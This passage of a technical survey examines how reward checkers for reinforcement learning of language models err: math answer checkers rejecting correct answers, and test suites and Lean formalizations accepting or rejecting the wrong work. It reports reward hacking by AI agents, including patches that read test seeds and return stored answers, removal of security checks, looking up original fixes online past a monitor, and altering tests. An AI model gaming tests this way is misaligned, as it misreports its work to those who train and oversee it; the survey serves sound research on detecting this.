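On the smaller models, BREAD and PrefixRL did slightly worse than GRPO, but each of those figures comes from a single run. Corrected hints made correct answers more frequent on both smaller models, but pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, was slightly lower than with GRPO.

Other ways of encouraging exploration did worse in Qu and colleagues' experiments. A bonus for more random token choices made the policy's output increasingly random but didn't make more of the hard problems solvable. Raising the upper clipping limit had a similar effect, although a modest increase had helped in *DAPO*. Rewarding pass@k directly didn't help either, because pass@k is also zero when every attempt fails.

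### Partial credit for tests passed

A simple way to grade failures in programming tasks is to reward the share of tests a program passes. A program that just returns n would pass two of the three Fibonacci tests, those for n = 0 and n = 1. Suppose a group of four contains this program, one correct program and two that pass nothing. With an all-or-nothing reward, the correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. With partial credit, the correct program gets +1.35 and the one that returns n gets +0.58, so the update makes a useless program more likely.

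Partial credit is more helpful when passing some tests reflects progress toward passing them all. A program with the right algorithm and a mistake in one unusual case should get more reward than one that crashes. Partial credit is riskiest when many of the tests are easy to pass without solving the task.

GRPO adds a further problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose four failed responses score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The mean is 0.1025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00433, so the last response gets

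(0.11 − 0.1025) / 0.00433 = 1.73

In a group that scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, the lone correct response also gets an advantage of 1.73. A difference of 0.01, which might be noise, has the same effect as finding the solution. Making all partial scores smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with them. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.0075 and 0.75.

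### Scores for single steps

Process rewards usually come from a second trained model that scores each step. The algorithm can then credit each step with the scores that follow it, so correct early steps need not receive the full penalty for an error in the last line. A failed response can still provide a useful training signal.

Adding up step scores, the obvious way to combine them, rewards length. If every plausible step scores 0.8, a response with ten steps gets 8 and one with twenty gets 16. The policy can raise its reward by splitting steps or repeating correct ones, without getting closer to the answer. It may also find phrasing that the judge overrates. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training, including models that score steps.

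There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and is normally 1 in RLVR. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem, this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It is also the only kind of reward for moves between states that guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a response of T steps add up to

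[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for the whole group because every response starts from the same problem. The final potential must also be fixed, usually at zero, or the sum will depend on how the response ends, as the proof in *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, shows.

Suppose the potential estimates the chance of success. In one response it goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0 at the end, which gives extra rewards of +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9. In another it goes from 0.2 to 0.1, stays there and ends at 0, which gives −0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both sets of extra rewards add up to −0.2. If GRPO adds the rewards over the whole response, subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, so the advantages are the same as without the extra rewards and a group where every response fails still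 produces no update.

Shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm credits steps separately. The opening step of the first response raised the estimated chance of success by 0.3, so it should be reinforced even if the response later failed. A step that repeats earlier work leaves a good estimate unchanged and gets no reward, which removes the incentive to pad. But if the algorithm judges each step only by its own change in potential, the theorem no longer rules out harm from a bad estimate. Good estimates are hard to get. The PPO critic that Wang and colleagues examined could distinguish correct from incorrect responses only near the end.

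### Combining a verifier with a reward model

A reward model can also score whole responses, which gives failed ones different rewards, but accuracy can collapse when the model is the only source of reward. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on math problems whose answers are hard for a rule-based verifier to check. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. On problems with easily checked answers, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

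Their method, HERO, uses the reward model only to rank responses that received the same verdict from the verifier. Let u be 0 for the lowest-scoring response with a given verdict, 1 for the highest, and in between for the others. The new rewards are

for a rejected response, −α + 2αu

for an accepted response, (1 − β) + 2βu

For easily checked problems, the researchers set α and β to 0.05, so rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. They doubled both values for other training data. An accepted response always gets a higher reward than a rejected one, regardless of the reward model's scores.

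When a group contains both passes and failures, the reward model makes only small adjustments. If one response in four passes, it gets an advantage of 1.73, and the three failures get −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70. If all four fail with rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Normalization stretches the small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Because those differences come entirely from the reward model, the method then depends on how well it ranks failures. Tao and colleagues instead measured how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, which was 79% of the time in the average group.

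They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned it briefly on 2,000 of its own correct responses, and then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems. The baselines used either the same verifier or the same reward model alone. In each cell of the table, the first number is average accuracy on four test sets with easily checked answers. The second is average accuracy on two sets with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

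| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best throughout. On OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, it beat the better of the two baselines by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The table gives the reward model alone identical scores on all four easily checked tests whether it was used to train on hard-to-check or mixed problems, which looks like a copying error. HERO's largest gain, 9.2 points over the verifier alone, shrinks to 3.8 over a baseline that uses a 7-billion-parameter language model as the verifier.

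Adding the two rewards worked less well than HERO, with the best weighted sum reaching 58.7 on the easily checked tests, compared with HERO's 62.0. Most of HERO's benefit came from grading rejected responses. On one of the hard-to-check tests, accuracy was 62.2 without grading, 65.2 with only accepted responses graded, 68.4 with only rejected ones graded, and 73.2 with both. Some of the rejected responses were probably correct answers in a form that the verifier couldn't match. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

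HERO also multiplies the rewards in a group by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues credit this weighting with a 1.2-point gain on the easily checked tests. But every response in a group gets the same weight, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it. The paper doesn't explain how the weight could still have an effect.

### Length penalties and truncated responses

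Training setups limit the length of a response, and a response that reaches the limit is usually cut off before it gives an answer. Counting it as a failure can punish sound reasoning, particularly on hard problems that need long solutions. Leaving such responses out of the update raised *DAPO*'s score on the AIME from 30% to 36%.

The later length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. Before the penalty, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. A correct response at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than any wrong response, but its advantage can be negative. If three short correct responses score 1 and a fourth correct one runs to the limit, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73.

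Heavier penalties can put wrong responses ahead of correct ones. Yan and colleagues tried adding scores for brevity and for lack of repetition, each between −1 and 1, to a correctness reward of 1 or −1. A correct but long and repetitive proof might then get 1 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.7, while a short wrong one might get −1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8. In a group with one of these correct proofs and three of the wrong ones, the correct proof has an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one has +0.58, so the update makes the correct proof less likely.

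Compared with GRPO using a correctness-only reward, the combined reward cut the average length on MathOlympiadBench from about 28,700 tokens to 14,900. It also lowered the number of problems solved from 61 to 59 on MathOlympiadBench and from 27 to 24 on PutnamBench. GDEPO avoids the reversal by letting the proof checker alone set the sign of the advantage when few proofs in a group pass, so that brevity and variety affect only the advantage's size. With this rule, the prover solved 62 problems on MathOlympiadBench, with an average length of about 15,600 tokens, and 31 on PutnamBench. The rule also produces an update when every proof fails, but that update can only make the failed proofs less likely, without pointing toward a correct one.

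## Errors of math answer checkers

Rule-based math checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. A problem that the policy solved can therefore look unsolved. If the checker rejects every correct response in a group, GRPO gets no signal from that problem.

### The steps of a check

A checker compares two pieces of text, but the same answer can be written in many ways. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a reinforcement learning framework, contains the usual checking steps in one short file, simplified from the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models.

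The code first extracts an answer from the response. It takes the contents of the last box or, if there is no box, looks for a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the text. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and the response is "The primes below 20 add up to 77, and there are 8 of them", the code extracts 8 and rejects a correct response. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that a search pattern that is too broad can turn incidental text into an answer. ModelScope's code also runs extraction on the answer key, so the key needs a box too. If the key is an unboxed ½ in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas, the code takes its last number, 2, so it rejects ½ and accepts 2.

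Normalization removes spaces, dollar signs and units from both answers. The list of units includes single letters such as a, c and m, so the code shortens both x + a and x + c to "x+" and treats them as the same answer.

String comparison accepts an answer if its normalized text is identical to that of the answer key. A checker that uses only string comparison rejects 2√2 when the key is √8, an example from *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026).

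If both texts are numbers, the next step compares their values. ModelScope's code first removes commas, because they may separate thousands. This turns the solutions "1,3" into 13 and "3,1" into 31, so the code rejects a correct list if its order differs from the key's. To allow for percentages, the code also accepts answers 100 times too large or too small, so 7,700 passes when the key is 77.

Symbolic comparison uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to convert both answers into expressions and test whether their difference simplifies to zero. This can match x² − 2x + 1 with (x − 1)², but the conversion can produce the wrong expression. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a checker that converted the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) documents failures of symbolic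 comparison in two other popular frameworks and proposes using a language model as the judge instead.

These errors can greatly change scores. When Hugging Face replaced its old checker with a new one, Math-Verify, and regraded 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems, models gained an average of 61 correct answers. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old checker couldn't extract boxed answers.

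*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* used three methods to grade the same 4,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Extraction | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line | String | 18.55% |
| "Answer:" line or box | String | 78.15% |
| Math-Verify's own | Symbolic | 96.35% |

The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to box its answers and often gave only a boxed answer. The post attributes the last 18.2 points to symbolic comparison. But Math-Verify also has its own extraction code, so some of that gain may come from extraction.

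### An audit with rewritten answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured which ways of writing an answer cause checker errors, which overall scores don't show. The paper uses metamorphic testing, which checks how a program responds to changes whose correct effect is known in advance. Xin rewrites an answer key without changing its meaning, such as by adding a final period or turning a fraction into a decimal. The rewritten answer is still correct, so a checker that rejects it has produced a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case by hand. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false positives in the same way.

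The audit applied 43 kinds of rewrites to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the answers came from existing datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals are rare in those datasets. The table covers only rewrites that preserve the answer's meaning.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
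| String, numeric and symbolic steps in sequence | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The second checker never rejected a correct answer, but it often failed to parse one and gave no verdict. Training still requires a reward for such a response, and a reward of 0 turns the failure into a false negative. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so naming the library alone doesn't specify how someone graded a model.

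Each of these rates covers only the kinds of answers that Xin judged the checker was meant to handle, although the paper describes them as results on identical inputs. For example, the string normalizer rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but its rate excludes both. Counting the omitted rewrites, the paper's figures imply that the string normalizer accepted about 87% of all rewrites and the plain-expression setting about 42%.

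Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. It accepts ½ in LaTeX but rejects the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is trivial text cleaning rather than difficult mathematical notation. But about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, which inflates their share of the failures. The default setting rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%) as it rejected these changes (37.2%). Models also tend to put a sentence's final period outside the box, where it doesn't cause a failure.

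Xin trained no models, so the audit doesn't show how these errors affect learning.

### Why off-by-one answers pass

The audit also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The checker that runs the three comparisons in sequence accepts a number if

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

This relative tolerance of one in ten thousand is useful for rounded decimals, such as 0.33333 for 1/3, but it also lets some wrong answers pass. An answer that is off by one has a relative error of 1/|key|. If the key is 5,000, the error is 0.0002 and the checker rejects the answer. If the key is 10,000 or larger, the error is at most 0.0001 and the checker accepts it.

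In Xin's tests, this checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers for which the reference answer was at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 for which it was smaller. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% doesn't show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

ModelScope's code has the same tolerance. When the answer key is one million, it accepts answers that are off by up to 100. This doesn't affect the AIME, where answers stop at 999, but it matters for counting problems, where answers can be large and off-by-one mistakes are common. Comparing whole numbers exactly and using the tolerance only for decimals would fix the problem.

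### Rechecking rejected answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives in real model output. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 math problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then reviewed these rejections, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found only one that was wrong.

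The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key. One problem asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that runs one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The key is a full sentence, and the checker rejected the answer "stopped". Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause, such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the response. Whether some rejections are errors depends on what the designer wants to reward. The paper lists 1.3% as a correct answer for a key of 1.27%, but a strict grader might reject it.

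Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to recognize false negatives. If Prime Verifier accepts a response, the reward is 1. If Prime Verifier rejects it, TinyV is given the problem, the key and the extracted answer, and the reward is 1 if TinyV judges the answer correct. TinyV can therefore correct Prime Verifier's false negatives, but it can't remove its false positives and may add new ones. Using TinyV made training about 6% slower. Training with a version that wrote out an analysis before its verdict gave similar results but took 54 hours instead of 19.

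Before testing TinyV, Xu and colleagues measured how false negatives affect GRPO. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the larger language models did so for only 35%. About 15% of the problems therefore had correct rollouts but appeared to have none. Over the whole run, false negatives averaged 20% of rollouts.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems, with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is their own set of 250 questions, each with an answer that Prime Verifier wrongly rejected.

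| Model and checker in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the benefit is on HardVerify-Math. Across the other three sets, the average gain is only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier graded those three sets, which could hide some improvement if the models trained with TinyV wrote correct answers in forms it rejects. But the training problems had already produced false negatives, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary training set.

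Training only on problems with easily checked answers avoids most false negatives, but it can lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on 5,000 such problems, less than it scored after training on harder-to-check problems with Prime Verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that the choice of verifier matters more when answers are hard to check.

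### Why the two studies' rates differ

Xin cites a false-negative rate of about 38% and credits it to Cai, Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on noisy rewards. The figure actually comes from TinyV, where it is the share of rejected responses that were correct. A false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. TinyV's abstract also wrongly describes the 38% as a share of all responses.

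The share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, it rejects 90 correct and 100 wrong responses, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If only 200 are correct, it rejects 20 correct and 800 wrong responses, and the share falls to about 2%. Xu and colleagues' data contain about a million responses, four per problem, of which 87,000 were wrongly rejected, which suggests a false-negative rate of roughly 10%.

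Xin's percentages are false-negative rates for constructed rewrites rather than real responses, so a rewrite that models almost never produce counts as much as one they produce all the time. These rates can't be a lower bound on the 38%, as Xin claims, because one of the four checkers had a rate of 46.2%. The studies also tested different checkers. Xin's method is good for finding specific bugs, but estimating how often training will punish correct work requires responses from the model being trained.

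### What false negatives teach a model

False negatives can train a model to favor one answer format. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but six give a fraction and two give a decimal that the checker rejects. If the checker accepted all eight, every advantage would be zero. With the two rejections, each response with a fraction gets an advantage of +0.58 and each response with a decimal gets −1.73. The update therefore makes decimal answers less likely, along with the sound reasoning in those two responses.

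If the checker consistently accepts one format, the policy can learn that format, and the errors become rarer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) models this situation by deliberately rejecting correct answers in the policy's most common format. A policy can't learn to match an answer key like the sentence about the stopped clock, because it can't know the expected wording. Such errors often affect much of a group at once. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem.

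A change of format can also look like a change in ability. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports results for CRISP, which trains a model to imitate the shorter responses it gives when told to be concise. The training used no reward from a checker, but it changed how the model wrote its answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the checker that looks only for an "Answer:" line, and fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify. Many of the new responses had an "Answer:" line but no box, and Math-Verify couldn't extract the answer from some of them. A second pass that read those lines recovered 3.2 of the 3.35 points lost.

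## Errors of test suites and proof checkers

Answer checkers for math mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that no test covers. Suppose a task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text, and the policy writes this Python function:

```
def longest_capital_run(text):
    count = 0
    for letter in text:
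        if letter.isupper():
            count = count + 1
        else:
            count = 0
    return count
```

The suite has three tests: "abCDE" should give 3, "xYZ" should give 2 and "hello" should give 0. The function passes all three and earns the full reward. But it only measures the run of capital letters at the end of the text, so for "Aaa" it returns 0 instead of 1.

A suite of valid tests passes every correct program, but it also passes a wrong program if no test uses an input on which that program fails. If a program is wrong on a share f of inputs and the suite has k tests with random inputs, the program passes with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes three tests 73% of the time and 105 tests about once in 60,000 tries. For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, the figures are 97% and 35%. Adding random tests therefore catches errors that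 affect many inputs much more reliably than errors that affect few. A wrong program that passes a suite once will pass it in every rollout that produces that program, so the error doesn't average out over training.

### Coding tasks that accept wrong patches

Agents that fix real software train on tasks from public code projects. The policy gets the project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and writes a patch, which is a set of edits. The project's tests determine the reward. Each task also comes with a reference patch, the fix the developers adopted.

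Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept wrong patches, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 issues from Python projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 each issue, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches, and 25 of them passed, across 14 tasks.

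A patch that passes may still be the right fix. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were essentially copies of the reference patch. For the other 11, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference patch. Of the 20 patches on these tasks, 18 gave a different result on at least one input, and every task had at least one such patch. The tests for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%, therefore accepted such a patch. The paper's first version gave 28.6% because it included the three tasks with copied fixes. One of the patches applied security settings only to the exact file names used in the test.

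The table shows how the result depends on the attacking model. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacking model | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, since a patch that differs from the reference elsewhere may still be a valid solution. When Rajan hid the reference, 28 of the 91 passing patches matched it, and an audit without this comparison would have counted them as exploits. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, the tests accepted a wrong patch for between two and four of 16 usable tasks. The exact number is unknown because Rajan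 had not kept the complete patches for two tasks and couldn't run the comparison on them.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Ordinary attempts may rarely exploit the weaknesses that an attack reveals in tests, so Rajan examined data that had already been used to train a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model for fixing software, was trained to imitate 5,016 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work. Its developers had kept only trajectories whose patches passed the tests.

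Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, after setting aside those whose text matched the reference. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case that the issue describes. Many differences were harmless, such as a different ordering or format. A language model reviewed all 169 and labeled 60 as wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. When a second model reviewed the same 169, the patches that both models labeled wrong made up 6.4% of the 873, and those that at least one labeled wrong made up 10.5%. No person checked these labels, and the scripts tried too few inputs to find every difference.

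One wrong fix detected the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. In a similar check of training data from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case described in the issue, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes.

These percentages are shares of accepted patches, not false-positive rates, which would also require the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected.

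### Tests that reject correct programs

A correct program fails if a test is wrong or checks for something that isn't in the task description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test that depends on an internal method and an internal flag, neither of which appears in the issue. A policy could fix the bug and still fail the test because it organized its code differently. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate probably doesn't apply to the whole set, since tasks look harder when their tests reject correct solutions.

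Tests that a language model writes to tighten a loose suite often reject correct programs. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from the audit. Of the 105 tests that ran and gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Causes included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behavior. If a program must pass every test in the suite, adding one such test makes every correct program fail.

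Running each new test on the reference patch catches these errors. The test must also fail on the wrong patch, or it adds nothing. When Rajan had a language model judge whether the tests would fail on the wrong patch, and didn't run them on the reference patch, the model labeled seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Checking both conditions by running the code worked much better. In a larger search of SWE-agent-LM's training data, Rajan found 324 wrong fixes and obtained tests that met both conditions for 290.

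Models can also learn to write better tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the share of tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix from 39.6% to 62.2%. But if a model is rewarded whenever programs pass its tests, it does best by writing tests that accept everything. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this "permissiveness collapse". They instead reward a test when the programs that pass it also tend to do well on a trusted suite.

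Adding tests can make a suite accept fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 100% to 80.52%. If the false-positive figures are the share of wrong solutions accepted, then Youden's index J, which measures how well a suite separates correct programs from wrong ones, fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78.

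### Rewards for coding agents

In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes both kinds of error in its training data. The team's pipeline turns changes to public projects into tasks and confirms that each test suite fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. This check doesn't ensure the tests match the written task. Some suites tested unrelated features, and some required a spelling mistake in the output.

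The team used a language model to flag tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved. Methods that make extra attempts at the hardest problems may therefore waste many of those attempts on faulty tasks. Training on the tasks left after filtering improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

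Agents can also pass by finding an existing solution instead of working one out. This happened in 4.32% of trajectories, and 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% overall. Better tests wouldn't help, because the retrieved patch may be correct. The team added a monitor that looked for suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix online, and penalized them during training.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, while the share that passed but triggered it fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The total pass rate dropped from 68.8% to 61.1%, which would look like a loss to anyone using only the tests. Training and evaluation used the same monitor, though, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass.

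### An experiment with loose and strict tests

False positives raise the training reward but don't necessarily make the policy worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested their effect in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data existed. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

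Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 250 tasks. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and from only the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise the same, with five random seeds each, 400 steps per run and groups of eight. The extra tests also graded the trained models on 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, another set of short programming problems.

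The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On the new tasks, training with the extra tests gave an advantage of 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result met that standard. But the standard was generous, since training raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The data are also consistent with a true advantage of 0.7 points, which would be a quarter or more of that gain.

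The extra tests also gave some wrong verdicts. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. One MBPP task is to find the longest run of capital letters, and its reference solution has a bug much like the one in the function above. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from that solution, so 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. The experiment therefore compared a loose suite with a stricter but imperfect one, which may have reduced the difference between the trained models.

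GRPO also helps explain why the loose tests did little damage. When a group contains both correct programs and false positives, they all get the same positive advantage, so training still favors correct programs over those that fail the loose tests. Every passing program failed the extra tests in only 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. The policy also did not appear to learn to exploit the loose tests, since the share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed at around 15% and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes.

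In an audit before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured, for each task, what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the same order. On the 77 tasks flagged in the audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

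Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The audit was less useful for predicting harm. On new tasks that the audit flagged, the Qwen model did 1.60 points worse after training with the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models showed no increase in false positives, although the Llama results do not rule out a moderate one.

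These results apply to small models writing short functions. Zhang found no programs that seemed designed to cheat the tests, whereas the Qwen team's agents sometimes altered tests or looked up solutions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about larger agents that can search for ways around a verifier.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Two studies of agents on real software reached different results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that about a quarter of passing patches on audited tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set, were false positives. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the audited tasks, with and without added tests. The added tests lowered the training reward by 13 points. But when the researchers used the same tests to regrade patches from the run without them, that run's reward fell by about as much. The stricter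 tests had therefore changed the score more than the policy's behavior, much as in Zhang's experiment. However, the added tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, so this was a weak test of what removing them would do.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a clear benefit from strengthening 4,889 test suites that were too loose. It trained on the same tasks with either the old or the new tests. Training with the new tests reached a score of 59.1 after 200 steps, while training with the old ones never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps. The effect was larger than Zhang's, probably in part because *Arctic-SWE* selected tasks with defective suites, whereas most of Zhang's training tasks showed no false positives in the audit. With the old tests, the system also retired tasks too early because it counted false successes as evidence that the policy had mastered a task. By step 250 it had retired 40.9%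 of tasks, compared with 29.0% with the new tests.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proofs avoid the problem of untested inputs. In Lean, a theorem about all whole numbers needs a proof that covers all of them. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and if it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and any axioms used.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. A mistake in translating the original problem into Lean can make the theorem false, too easy or different from the original. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems for such mistakes.

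In one problem, the set M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and the set N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M, plus the number 1. The task in Lean is to prove that M is a proper subset of N, but the formal statement uses natural numbers, and Lean defines subtraction on those as 0 whenever the result would be negative. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b becomes 0, and the formula gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, so the formal statement is false. Even a policy that can solve the original problem can't prove it, and every valid attempt earns a reward of 0.

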